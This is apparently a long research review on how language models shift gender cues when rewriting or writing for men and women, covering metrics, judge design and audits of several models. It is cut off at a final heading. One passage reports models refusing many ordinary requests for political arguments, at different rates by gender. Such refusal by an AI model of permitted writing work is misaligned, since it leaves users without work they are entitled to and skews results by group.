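A language model can compare rewrites on properties that are hard to count, such as warmth. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, did this with messages written for male or female recipients. GPT-4o scored each pair from −3 to 3 in 19 categories, including politeness, directness and affection. Because such judges can favour whichever text comes first, the researchers had it score each pair twice, in both orders, and combined the results:

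ε = ½(ε_a − ε_b)

If the judge gives a 2 to whichever text comes first, the result is 0. If it gives 2 in one order and −1 in the other, the result is 1.5. The researchers then averaged the scores in each category and applied the signed-rank test.

They also checked the judge in three ways. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the pattern across the 19 categories correlated with the original at 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for political arguments. When they replaced gendered words in the texts with neutral ones, the correlation with the original results was 0.99 for both, so the judge was not just reacting to words such as "man" and "woman", though it could still have reacted to stereotyped subjects. Human annotators also found differences in the same direction.

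To compare models, Pauli and colleagues add up the absolute values of the 19 average differences. This total can count the same difference several times, because categories such as "affectionate", "relational" and "communal" overlap. Random variation also increases the total, as it does with Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Agreement between judges is weaker evidence if the judges share a stereotype. In *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), people rated how masculine or feminine chatbots seemed, and some raters used topics as well as style. One treated football as a masculine cue, then remarked that she was a woman and had watched a game the day before. A narrow question therefore works better than "Which text sounds more feminine?" For example, a judge could be asked to list every person, product, place and activity that appears in only one of the two rewrites, which people can then check against the texts.

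### Comparing the gap with real writers

To test for exaggeration, a researcher compares the gap between a model's female and male rewrites with the gap between women's and men's own writing. In the Twitter sample, women used about 1.3 more emoticons and abbreviations per 100 words than men. If a model's female rewrites of similar posts contained 5.2 more per 100 words than its male rewrites, its gap would be four times the human gap. This ratio can become very large when the human gap is close to zero, so researchers should also report the difference between the two gaps.

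A shift in vocabulary should be compared with the gap between men and women who write about the same things, which is usually smaller than the overall gap. For topics, the baseline should be zero, because both rewrites start from the same review and a faithful rewriter would keep its subject. The overall gap in topics between male and female human writers would be far too lenient a standard.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) calculate such a ratio in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*. They had six language models fill in a personality questionnaire about a job candidate, changing only the candidate's sex, and compared the results with people's descriptions of themselves. On emotionality, the difference between women and men in Claude's Korean answers had a Cohen's d of 2.04, compared with 0.41 for Koreans' self-descriptions, a ratio of about 5. A bootstrap with 2,000 resamples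 gave a range of 1.88 to 2.21 for Claude's figure. The researchers caution that the ratio compares magnitudes only, because rating a stranger and describing oneself are different tasks.

Cohen's d has another drawback here, because it divides the gap between the groups by the spread within each group. Suppose that male and female texts differ by one pronoun per 100 words in both a model's writing and people's, but the model's texts vary half as much within each group. The model's d will be twice as large as people's. Comparing plain rates avoids that problem.

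A total can also match the human one because errors in its parts offset each other. The model Syn-Pro, answering in Japanese, showed a gender difference in emotionality of d = 0.54, close to the human 0.47. But it exaggerated the difference in sentimentality (0.63, compared with 0.39 for humans) and slightly reversed the difference in anxiety (−0.04, compared with 0.14). A rewriter could match the overall human gap by adding too many mentions of husbands and too few exclamation marks, so each kind of change needs its own comparison.

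### Amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced a widely used measure of whether a model strengthens an association in its training data. They worked with programs that label images, but the formula applies to words as well. The bias score of an item o towards a gender g is the share of its occurrences that go with that gender:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ_g′ c(o, g′)

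In their main example, women were the cooks in about 66% of the training images of cooking. In the trained model's predictions for new images, they were the cooks in 84%, an amplification of 0.18. The average amplification covers each item and the gender that it leans towards in the training data:

mean amplification = (1/|O|) Σ [b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g)], for pairs with b*(o, g) > 1/|G|

Here b* is the score in the training data, b̃ is the score in the output, |O| is the number of items, and |G| is the number of genders. The average across the activities in the image collection was 0.05.

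The table applies the formula to two words, with invented counts from equal amounts of text by or for each gender.

| Word | Human texts (women, men) | Rewrites (female, male) | Leans towards | Bias score | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cute" | 60, 40 | 80, 20 | Women | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.20 |
| "transmission" | 20, 80 | 10, 90 | Men | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.10 |

The mean amplification is 0.15.

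The score depends only on proportions, which is a serious limitation for rewriting. In the earlier made-up reviews, 30 in every 1,000 by women and 3 in every 1,000 by men mention a manicure. If a model puts manicures into 250 of every 1,000 female rewrites and 25 of every 1,000 male ones, the bias score stays at 0.91 and the amplification is zero, even though the gap has grown from 27 reviews in every 1,000 to 225.

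The formula also skips items that men and women use equally often. *DPA* (2024), which proposes a different measure, notes that earlier work had found this failure on balanced datasets. If men and women mention salads equally often, b* is 0.5 and doesn't pass the threshold, even if the model assigns nearly all mentions of salads to women. The inputs of paired rewrites can't serve as the baseline for the same reason. Each input counts once for each gender, so every word scores 0.5. The baseline has to come from separate texts by men and women.

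Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found further problems with the formula when the groups differ in size. In one image collection, men appeared in about 71% of the images but only 56% of those with ovens. Men were therefore underrepresented in the oven images, but the formula classed ovens as male because 56% is more than half. When the trained model associated ovens with women more strongly, the formula counted this as a decrease in bias.

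They also showed that the measure doesn't separate errors about objects from errors about gender. In the same images, men's share of keyboards rose from 70% to 83% in the model's predictions because the model labelled too many of the people near keyboards as men. It actually predicted keyboards less often for men than it should have. When studying rewritten text, researchers can avoid this confusion by using the gender they requested instead of one a classifier predicted from the output.

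Wang and Russakovsky propose a separate measure for each direction. The one suited to rewriting compares how often an item appears for each gender in the output with how often it does in the human data. An increase adds to the amplification score if the item is already associated with that gender, and subtracts from it otherwise. In the manicure example, the rate rises by 0.220 for women and 0.022 for men, so the score is (0.220 − 0.022)/2, or about 0.10, whereas the original formula does not detect the change.

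### Caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang's test needs no human texts. They define a caricature as a text that exaggerates a group's defining characteristics in a way that sets the group apart, at the expense of responding to the topic. A caricature must meet two criteria: individuation, which means the text can be distinguished from a default response to the same topic, and exaggeration, which means it resembles generic text about the group more than it should. Exaggeration here is measured against the model's own output, so it doesn't mean a gap larger than the one in human texts.

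Their main experiment used GPT-4 to write comments for an online forum. The prompts combined 15 personas, such as "woman", "nonbinary person" and "conservative", with a range of topics. They generated 100 comments for each combination. They also generated two kinds of default text, one by an unspecified "person" on the same topic and one by the persona on no particular topic.

Researchers measured individuation by training a classifier to distinguish the persona's comments from the default person's comments on the same topic. Accuracy close to 50% means the persona made no detectable difference.

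Measuring exaggeration takes more steps. The researchers used the log-odds method from *Fightin' Words* to find words that distinguish the two kinds of default text, keeping those with a z-score above 1.96. They averaged the vectors of the persona words and subtracted the average for the topic words. The result is an axis running from the topic to the persona. For each set of comments, they then calculated s, its average cosine similarity with this axis, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

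exaggeration = (s_target − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

Here s_topic is the value for the default person's comments, and s_persona is the value for the persona's comments without a topic. In an invented example where s_topic is −0.10, s_persona is 0.30 and the comments being tested score 0.10, the exaggeration is 0.5. This means the comments are halfway between an ordinary response to the topic and generic text in the persona's voice.

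The classifier distinguished every persona from the default more often than chance. "Woman" and "man" were the hardest to distinguish in the forum comments, but accuracy was above 95% for every persona in a second experiment, which used interview questions. Exaggeration in the forum comments was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and lowest for women and men. For example, when the topic was computers and electronics, the nonbinary persona wrote about identity instead. A later study, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), also suggests that models are more likely to portray marginalised gender and ethnic groups in flat, repetitive ways.

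General topics such as "health" produced more caricature than specific ones. This is mildly encouraging for rewriting, where the input is usually very specific. But a low caricature score does not rule out stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues found that the "woman" persona's comments scored low despite containing various stereotypes. One of GPT-4's texts for this persona was about a new vacuum cleaner that made her cleaning routine easier.

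A researcher could adapt the test to rewriting by using the neutral rewrites as the topic default and texts that the model writes "as a woman", with no message to rewrite, as the persona default. The score would then indicate how far a female rewrite has moved from the message towards the generic text the model writes "as a woman". It would not separate topic from vocabulary, since both "manicure" and "omg" could lie at the persona end of the axis.

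### A procedure for researchers

The following procedure combines these methods for a single model and one kind of text, such as restaurant reviews.

1. Collect at least 300 inputs, half by women and half by men. Even if none of 300 pairs contains a topic shift, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.
2. Generate female, male and neutral rewrites of each input at the model's normal settings, with about four samples of each. Save the exact prompts.
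3. Have two people sort the changes in one sample per input into explicit gender words, topic shifts and vocabulary shifts, with the requested gender hidden. Report how often they agree.
4. Calculate the log-odds difference and z-score for every word in the full set. Read the highest-scoring words in context before calling them topics or vocabulary.
5. Test the main differences by swapping labels within inputs, and use the bootstrap for ranges when many inputs contain the feature.
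6. If the set is too large to sort by hand, use a topic classifier or a language model as a judge. First check it against the hand-sorted sample and against edits that change only the wording.
7. Compare topic shifts with zero, and vocabulary shifts with texts by real men and women on the same subjects. The human texts should be of similar length and come from the same kind of website.
8. Report each kind of change separately, as a rate per 100 words or per 100 rewrites, for each requested gender. A single combined score would let a drop in emoticons hide a rise in manicures.

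## What do current chat models do when told the writer's gender?

Chat models change their tone and sometimes add details when given only a gender, but few studies have tested this by having them rewrite a text. The closest test used Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Larger and more recent studies had models chat with people, describe a persona, or write messages to men and women. Those tasks show which gender cues the models produce, but they don't start with an original message that a model could distort.

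### Three versions of the same situation

Arora, Karimi and Flek (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors*, tested whether models answer questions less accurately when the same facts appear in a different style. They used 1,954 items from SocialIQA, each with a short description of an everyday social situation, a question about it and three possible answers. A 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 paraphrased the descriptions in a "male", a "female" and an "ambiguous" style.

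The researchers let the model change tone and vocabulary but told it to keep the meaning, the point of view and the gender in the original sentence. They asked for all three styles in a single reply, in that order. The model therefore had the male version in its context when it wrote the female one, which may have made the two differ more.

| Style | Most distinctive words, with number of uses |
|---|---|
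| Male | "buddies" (105), "buddy" (80), "hand" (28), "stepped" (28), "headed" (28) |
| Female | "gently" (43), "herself" (39), "adorable" (35), "beautiful" (29), "money" (28) |
| Ambiguous | "individual" (52), "leaving" (48), "experienced" (41), "resulting" (39), "social" (34) |

Replacing "friends" with "buddies" changes only the vocabulary, but "gently" and "adorable" can add description that was not in the original. "Herself" may mean that the model sometimes turned the person in the story into a woman, despite the instruction to keep the gender. None of the words refers to a stereotyped subject such as cars or manicures, but a list of five words per style would show only the most frequent shifts.

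The changes were also fairly rare. Fewer than one male version in ten contained "buddy" or "buddies". Age had a much stronger effect. In versions for writers under 20, "totally" appeared 753 times, as in "totally bailed on their stressful life".

Arora and colleagues checked whether the styles matched real usage by scoring a tenth of the paraphrases with LexHub, a tool that weights words by how much men and women use them on social media. The female version scored as more female than the male one in 72% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers then tried a prompt that described men's language as forceful, competitive and prone to sarcasm and insults, and women's as tentative, emotional and full of compliments and apologies. With this prompt, that share fell to 64%, and the total gap in scores between male and female versions shrank by more than half.

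*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* cites this finding as a reason to name a group and let the model infer the style. The finding is weaker than it looks, because chance could explain a difference of eight points with only about 195 pairs, and the 72% was the best result from eight combinations of model settings. The other seven ranged from 53% to 70%.

### What the paraphrases added

The rewrites probably kept most of the original meaning. Llama 2 answered 57.9% of the questions correctly from the original descriptions, 57.6% from the male versions and 56.8% from the female ones. Mistral 7B answered 66.4%, 64.3% and 63.8% correctly. But each question tests only the part of a description that bears on its answer, so a rewrite could add a compliment elsewhere without affecting the score.

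The researchers therefore read some of the paraphrases that had led to wrong answers. Where only the female version had caused an error, 32% of the paraphrases added information that was not in the original, compared with 9% where only the male version had. The additions generally made people in the story nicer or more polite. These percentages are consistent with 9 of 28 texts and 2 of 23, so the gap could be due to chance. Paraphrases that cause wrong answers are also likely to be worse than average.

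A sentiment score supports the same conclusion. In pairs that matched LexHub's classification of male and female language, the female version was less positive only 34% of the time. Making a woman's text more cheerful can change the opinion she expressed, even if the subject stays the same.

The "ambiguous" version cannot serve as a neutral baseline for judging which gendered version changed more. Words like "individual" suggest a deliberate effort to avoid gender, and the resulting English was unusual. Its GPT-2 perplexity was 119, compared with 78 for the original descriptions, 79 for the female versions and 94 for the male versions.

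### Other rewriting studies

Mankarious and Zirikly used GPT-4o to write "female" versions of men's Arabic posts, but their instructions specified a trait such as politeness, so the output is little evidence of what GPT-4o would do if told only the writer's gender. GPT-4o also probably left things out, at least in longer posts. The men's posts averaged 34 words, while the versions in which only grammatical gender should have changed averaged 26, and adding a feminine ending doesn't shorten a sentence. Rewriting the posts for a male writer as well would have shown whether the omissions had anything to do with gender.

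In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B rewrote test questions in the style of 1,200 personas, mainly to measure how well other models answered them. The researchers started with 100 descriptions of people's jobs and interests and made 12 versions of each by adding one more trait, such as an age range, a native language, or "male", "female" or "LGBTQ+". They used such detailed personas because they found in early trials that naming a single demographic trait risked overemphasising it. A request to rewrite something "as a woman" names only one trait, so it may carry the same risk.

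A third study, *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026), had Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 rewrite sentences into masculine, feminine and neutral forms, but the gender was that of the person described, not the writer. The automatic score counted words such as "he", "woman" and "person", so changing "she" to "he" throughout would score well without making the writer sound like a man.

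### Chatting in a masculine or feminine style

The best evidence on recent models comes from conversations. *A Cracked Mirror* reports on text chats that 1,060 American adults had with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5 in October 2026. Each participant had five three-minute chats with the same model. They knew they were talking to an AI and were told not to ask about its gender. After each chat, they rated their partner from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine) and explained why. The analysis covers 5,264 chats.

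Before each chat, the software randomly picked one of the same seven levels and put it in the model's instructions. The researchers told the model to let this level shape its tone, wording and communication style. They asked for masculine-coded or feminine-coded language but never told the model to be a man or a woman. They gave no examples of either style and banned emojis.

| Level in the model's instructions | Number | Average rating |
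|---|---|---|
| Very masculine | 0 | 1.76 |
| Moderately masculine | 1 | 1.98 |
| Slightly masculine | 2 | 2.27 |
| Neither masculine nor feminine | 3 | 2.73 |
| Slightly feminine | 4 | 3.52 |
| Moderately feminine | 5 | 3.88 |
| Very feminine | 6 | 4.27 |

The ratings rise with the instructions but span only 2.5 points instead of 6. If the ratings followed bell curves with the reported spread, a random "very feminine" chat would be rated more feminine than a random "very masculine" one about 89% of the time. A random "moderately masculine" chat would be rated more feminine than a "very masculine" one only 54% of the time.

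This compression towards the midpoint can occur even when the models' text is strongly gendered. Because the scale stops at 0, disagreement about a "very masculine" chat can only pull its average rating towards the midpoint. Participants may also have had different ideas of what "very" means, and some seemed reluctant to endorse a stereotype.

The ratings also cannot show whether the models exaggerated, because nobody rated chats with real men and women. Some exaggeration seems likely, because the average chat contained fewer than six replies from the model, each of at most 200 characters, and real people would probably reveal little about their gender in so few words.

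### A neutral style that leans masculine

When the instructions called for a style that was neither masculine nor feminine, the average rating was 2.73, slightly to the masculine side of the midpoint. The standard error was 0.05, so the difference from the midpoint is unlikely to be due to chance. Women rated these chats as slightly more masculine than men did, but this difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

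The "very feminine" instruction moved the average 1.54 points from this neutral style, and the "very masculine" one moved it 0.97. A single step from neutral to "slightly feminine" moved it 0.79, nearly as far as all three steps in the masculine direction. On this evidence, the models' neutral style is closer to their masculine style than to their feminine one. The researchers caution that the models were told to write in a neutral style, so the result does not establish how they write when their instructions don't mention gender.

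### Sports, relationships and other cues

The software also randomly assigned each chat a topic (sports, relationships or commuting) or left the topic open. Under the masculine instructions, chats about sports received the most masculine ratings and chats about relationships the least masculine. Commuting and open chats fell in between. The order was broadly the same for all three models. Under the feminine instructions, the topic made much less difference.

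Because the assignment was random, the topic itself must have affected the ratings, whether through the model's replies, the participants' messages or the way people judged them. A rewriting model could therefore make a text seem more masculine just by adding a reference to sport.

Participants' explanations also mixed style with subject. Models given feminine instructions wrote longer replies containing "aww", "oooh", "sweetie" and "darling". Some participants found these replies warm or cheerful, and others found them annoying. Participants described the shorter, more direct masculine replies as "logical" or "to the point" but also as "blunt" or "rude". One person called a very masculine Mistral partner a "gym bro", and another said that a moderately feminine Claude was "like a teen girl". GPT-5.5 appeared to exaggerate less, but one participant still rated it slightly feminine for using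 "honey".

Knowledge of a subject could outweigh all of this. One participant rated a "very feminine" partner as slightly masculine because of its knowledge of mixed martial arts and because it sounded "like my husband or brother". Another account linked yoga with femininity and basketball with masculinity. Participants also read age and lifestyle into the replies. A non-binary participant compared a partner with neutral instructions to a "sixth grade soccer mom".

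The researchers offer these remarks as illustrations and did not count how often each cue occurred. Mistral's chats were also longer, averaging 6.9 exchanges compared with about 5 for the other two models, so its cues had more chance to accumulate. Mistral also received the most feminine ratings under the feminine instructions.

### How the wording of a persona prompt matters

The instruction in these chats was a number on a scale, but developers more often give a model a persona. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compares nine ways of doing so, combining three formats with three ways of signalling gender and ethnicity. The format was direct ("You are a Hispanic woman"), third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") or an interview in which the persona states its gender when asked. The signal was a plain description, a label like those on a form ("a person of gender 'female'") or a title and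 surname ("Ms. Hernandez"). Five open models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity.

"Marked words" are words that appear significantly more often in texts for one group than in texts for a reference group, which for gender was men. In all five models, self-descriptions had the fewest marked words when the prompt used a name and an interview.

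Prompts that used a name or an interview format also reduced the differences between groups. With a plain description and the direct format, the number of marked words in Llama 3.3 70B's self-descriptions had an estimated standard deviation across groups of about 14. Using a name lowered this by about 6, and using an interview by about 5.

A gender label can affect which details a model includes. For white women, the most frequent marked words included "blonde", "slender" and "yoga". For white men, they included "stubble", "computer" and "beer". For white non-binary people, they included "gender", "binary" and "pronouns", so the text was about the persona's gender itself. However, a request for a self-description invites details about looks and hobbies, unlike a request to rephrase a restaurant review.

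Larger models were not better. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B produced the most marked words, and OLMo 2 7B, one of the two smallest models, did best overall.

A low count may mean that the model wrote about a woman without stereotyping her, or that "Ms." was too weak a signal to affect the text. Names can also introduce unwanted associations. Models sometimes treated surnames common among Black Americans as French, and one described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris. If the same thing happened in rewriting, a prompt that avoided gender stereotypes might still add details based on a mistaken nationality.

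### Messages written to women and to men

Two audits from January 2026 varied the reader's gender, not the writer's. Pauli and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. They used 150 requests for personal messages, such as asking a coworker to swap shifts, and 150 for political arguments. Each request had two versions that differed only in whether the recipient or audience was male or female.

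All the models wrote more affectionate, polite and relationship-focused messages to women, and more direct and goal-focused messages to men. The difference was larger for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.1, so it does not necessarily shrink in newer models. Human annotators confirmed the pattern in Llama 3.3's texts, but they often disagreed about individual pairs.

GPT-4o, which scored the messages, found at least one difference in 94% of Llama 3.3's pairs, but it had been told to avoid a score of zero whenever possible and to choose a side even if the difference was minor. The average scores are more informative than this percentage because small random choices in opposite directions cancel out.

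Simple word counts from Llama 3.3's political arguments show changes in content as well as tone:

| Word | Arguments for women | Arguments for men |
|---|---|---|
| "family" | 62 | 32 |
| "child" | 31 | 4 |
| "freedom" | 14 | 35 |
| "innovation" | 2 | 27 |

For example, when the model argued against a carbon tax, the version for women was about grocery bills and single mothers, while the version for men was about job losses in male-dominated industries. Changing the reasons this way would be a topic shift if the model were rewriting somebody's existing argument.

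Some models refused to write such arguments. GPT-5 refused 85% of the requests aimed at women and 69% of those aimed at men, and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 46% and 40%. No model refused to write a personal message, even though those requests also stated the recipient's gender. Refusals probably depend more on the combination of politics and a targeted group than on gender alone. A rewriting study should still count refusals separately for each gender, because a model that refuses more often for one gender leaves a biased sample of texts to compare.

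Islam studied short messages about energy and climate written by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. The main set has 1,320 messages. Each prompt gave the readers' gender and age group, a position for or against fossil fuels, a region of the United States and a theme such as health or the economy. A persuasion index adds the balance of strong and weak verbs, the balance of words expressing certainty ("must") and hedges ("might"), and a small amount for every command. The last column of the table gives the published test results converted to Cohen's d.

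| Model | Index for women | Index for men | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Mistral Large | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

These effects are small, and Mistral's could easily be due to chance. The clearest difference within the index was in certainty, as all three models hedged less when writing to men (d of about 0.3 for each). The verb scores are less reliable, since the published examples suggest that the program counted nouns such as "trips" and "storms" as verbs.

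Islam reports that adding a theme and region amplified the differences. The comparison is shaky because the set without them has only 48 messages, or eight per gender for each model. In that set, GPT-4o used words about ability more for women (odds ratio 0.33), while Llama 3.3 used them more for men (2.66).

In the larger set, models chose different content by gender even when the theme and region were the same. GPT-4o's most male-leaning nouns included "market", "trailblazer" and "adventure", and its most female-leaning ones included "comfort", "turtle" and "home". One of Mistral's messages promised older men that clean energy would save them cash for fishing trips.

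A model can also use the writer's gender to adapt its reply to the writer as a reader. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) examines LLM feedback on student essays. When cues suggested a female student, the feedback had more varied sentences, including questions and exclamations, and more first-person pronouns. When cues suggested a male student, the feedback was more abstract and used more academic vocabulary. A user who types "I'm a woman, please rewrite this" gives the gender of both the text's writer and the reply's reader, and the model may adapt to either.

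### What carries over to rewriting

The direction of the style change probably carries over to current chat models. Llama 2's paraphrases, the 2026 chats and the messages in both audits all link women with warmth and softness, and the chats and audits also link men with directness. These patterns appear even though the models differ in age and maker and the tasks are very different. A user who asks one of these models to rewrite a blunt complaint as if a woman had written it will probably get a gentler one.

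Writing *as* a woman and writing *to* a woman are different tasks, yet the models appear to use much the same language for both. They may have one "feminine" style that they apply whenever the writer or the reader is a woman. The Mermaid sentence was supposed to change only the writer, but it also read as if it had a new reader. Researchers could test this by varying both genders at once, for example by requesting the same message from a woman to a man and from a man to a woman. If the language is as soft when only the reader is a woman as when only the writer is, the model isn't imitating how women write.

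The amount of change in subject matter seen when a model writes a climate message from scratch does not carry over to rewriting. A model writing from scratch has to invent details, such as fishing trips, while a rewriting model can keep the details already in the text. Llama 2's paraphrases suggest that a rewriting model mostly will, though with some invented kindness in the female versions, but they are weak evidence about newer models. SocialIQA's descriptions are also short third-person accounts of other people, without phrases like "my wife", so they could not show whether a chat model would change the writer's wife to a husband, as the older restaurant review models did.

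If the neutral style also leans masculine in rewriting, a request for a female writer should change a text more than a request for a male writer, even when women wrote half of the originals.

The advice about prompts is the least certain to apply to rewriting. Prompts that used names and interviews reduced stereotypes when models invented a person, but a rewriting prompt already includes a sample of the person's own writing. That sample may limit stereotyping more than whether the prompt says "a woman" or "Ms. Hernandez".

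## Does rewriting shift gender cues when no gender is requested?

Rewriting does shift gender cues, at least in the older models researchers have tested. When models merely rephrased speeches by members of the US Congress, the speaker's gender became harder to predict, and the predictions leaned towards "male".

This matters for measurement because a model's ordinary editing can be mistaken for an effect of the requested gender. For instance, if a model removes half the pronouns from any text it rewrites, both its "male" and its neutral rewrites will have fewer pronouns than the originals.

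### How much models change when they edit

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares editing by models with editing by people. The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

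The study measured the change in vocabulary as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the word counts of the draft and the revision. The divergence was about 0.2 to 0.3 for the students' own revisions, averaged 0.476 for Claude's general revisions, and was above 0.7 for many of GPT-5 mini's. These figures show that the models changed the vocabulary far more than the students did, though they are not the share of words replaced.

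The models also changed the essays a lot under a prompt that the researchers call "minimal", where Claude's average was 0.570. However, that prompt told the model to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length, which does not limit it to small edits. Asking for only grammar revisions had much less effect. On a measure of meaning, Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.039 and 0.051 in one set of grammar edits, compared with at least 0.24 under the "minimal" prompt.

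Even a grammar edit can change the message, though. One student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars, because the perks do not outweigh the cons. Claude dropped "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

Some of the words that changed in Abdulhai and colleagues' study are gender cues, although the study did not measure gender. The models' general revisions cut pronouns by 40–60% and determiners by 25–50%, while the students usually changed each part of speech by less than 5%. In the British non-fiction that Argamon and colleagues studied, women used 38% more pronouns than men, so halving the women's rate would put it about 30% below the men's. Men used 8% more determiners than women, and cutting the men's rate by a quarter would put it about 19% below the women's. The same edit could therefore make an essay's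 pronouns look more male and its determiners more female, and both changes would be larger than the original gender gap.

A model's style is also hard to edit out. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people revised a language model's text to match their own style. Their edits brought the text closer to their unassisted writing, but it still resembled the model's writing more than their own.

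### Speeches in Congress

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* covers more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets, but its gender results come from only one. That dataset contains speeches by 710 members of Congress, half of them women, with up to about 4,000 words per member. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote the speeches using two main prompts, neither of which mentioned gender. One was "Rephrase the following text", and the other was a request for the best syntax and grammar, plus any other necessary revisions.

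The researchers trained several kinds of classifier on the original speeches, then tested them on other speeches and on the rewrites. The average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives both genders equal weight, fell from 0.694 on the speeches to 0.623 on the rewrites. Guessing scored 0.495, so the rewriting removed a little over a third of the classifiers' advantage over guessing.

This may overstate how much gender information disappeared, because the classifiers were trained only on unedited speeches. A classifier trained on rewrites might do better, just as newly trained classifiers in Subramanian and colleagues' experiment recovered attributes that a discriminator had missed.

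When a rewrite turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, the change was more often from "female" to "male" than the reverse, with an effect size (d) of 0.37. This d compares repeated runs of the classifiers, not individual speakers, so it doesn't measure how many women's speeches were misclassified as male after rewriting. The shift towards "male" was small compared with the shifts towards predicting that a speaker was a Democrat (1.35) or older (1.09). It is consistent with the 2026 chat experiment, in which people rated a supposedly neutral style as slightly masculine.

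The dates of the speeches could have affected the results. The researchers balanced the sample by gender, party and age, but the records go back to the 1870s, and few women served in the earlier Congresses. The classifiers may therefore have learned to associate old-fashioned language with men. If rewriting modernised that language, gender would become harder to predict, but the errors should lean towards "female". Dates might therefore explain part of the fall in accuracy, but not why the errors lean towards "male".

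### Which differences survived

The table shows how often the speakers used some kinds of words, per 100 words, before and after GPT-3.5 rephrased the speeches.

| Kind of word | Men, original | Women, original | Men, rephrased | Women, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 8.52 | 8.01 | 8.45 | 7.99 |
| Social words, such as "care" and "mother" | 7.51 | 8.26 | 6.14 | 6.69 |
| Emotion and tone, such as "happy" and "wrong" | 4.62 | 4.78 | 5.70 | 5.96 |
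| "I", "me" and "mine" | 1.65 | 1.76 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Tentative words, such as "maybe" and "if" | 1.41 | 1.30 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Negative emotion | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Anxiety | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

A rewrite can look male even though the gender gap survives, as happened with the social words. After rephrasing, women's speeches still had more of these words than men's, but fewer than men's originals had. A classifier trained on the originals would therefore treat the women's new rate as a sign of a male speaker. Words for emotion and tone became more common instead, and men's rephrased speeches had more of them than women's originals. The tilt towards "male" must be the net result of many such changes.

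The differences in articles, social words and anxiety words generally remained after rewriting. The gap in articles was 0.52 words per 100 in the original texts and between 0.46 and 0.59 in the rewrites across the three models and two prompts.

The researchers report that GPT-3.5's rephrasing largely erased the gender difference in negative emotion words, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference was statistically significant in the originals (p = 0.001) and not after rephrasing (p = 0.230), yet the averages in the table differ by 0.02 both times. The first p-value also looks too low, since dividing the same speeches by party gave a larger gap (0.03) but a higher p-value (0.011).

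The difference in the use of "I" shrank more consistently, in five of the six combinations of model and prompt. The exception was Gemini with the grammar prompt, where it grew from 0.11 to 0.14.

### Asking in a hedged or a direct way

A model can also respond to gender cues in the user's request. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 reword 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, each in two ways. The version associated with women had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives and uses of "we". The version associated with men was direct and used "I". For example, when the original request was "Can you write one cover letter for UK Tourist Visa", the hedged version began "Could you possibly help us out by drafting a cover letter", and the direct one began "Write a cover letter".

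GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama 3 model then answered both versions. All four used longer words in emails when the request was direct. The table gives GPT-4's averages. The formality score rises with the proportion of nouns and similar words, and the reading level is a US school grade.

| Measure | Hedged request | Direct request |
|---|---|---|
| Formality, emails | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| Formality, job applications | 66.0 | 67.7 |
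| Reading level, emails | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Reading level, job applications | 13.3 | 13.7 |

These differences are consistent but small, at less than half a school grade. When GPT-4 judged which of two authors seemed more competent, it called 67 of 103 pairs a tie, chose the reply to the direct request in 25, and chose the reply to the hedged request in 11. Van Koevering and Field also describe the replies to hedged requests as shorter, but in the main experiment this was true only of GPT-4's emails.

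The reading levels come from a second experiment, which added "Sign off as" and a common man's or woman's name to each request. The phrasing still affected the replies, but the name had no significant effect on their length, complexity, hedges or expressive adjectives. The name identified the letter's supposed writer, so naming the writer may also have little effect in rewriting when the user doesn't ask for the style to match, especially in a formal letter.

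However, the comparison between phrasing and names is uneven because a name adds one cue, while the rewording changed the whole request. The hedged email requests contained nine hedges on average and the direct ones about three, yet only about 5% of real requests contained any. Three people also rated the hedged requests as less realistic than the direct ones (3.35 versus 4.33 out of 5). Real women's and men's requests probably differ much less than the hedged and direct ones do, so the effect on real users should be smaller too.

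The link between hedging and women also depends on the setting. In the Congress speeches, men used tentative words slightly more often than women. The experiment shows how models respond to people who hedge, whatever their gender.

### Copying the user's style

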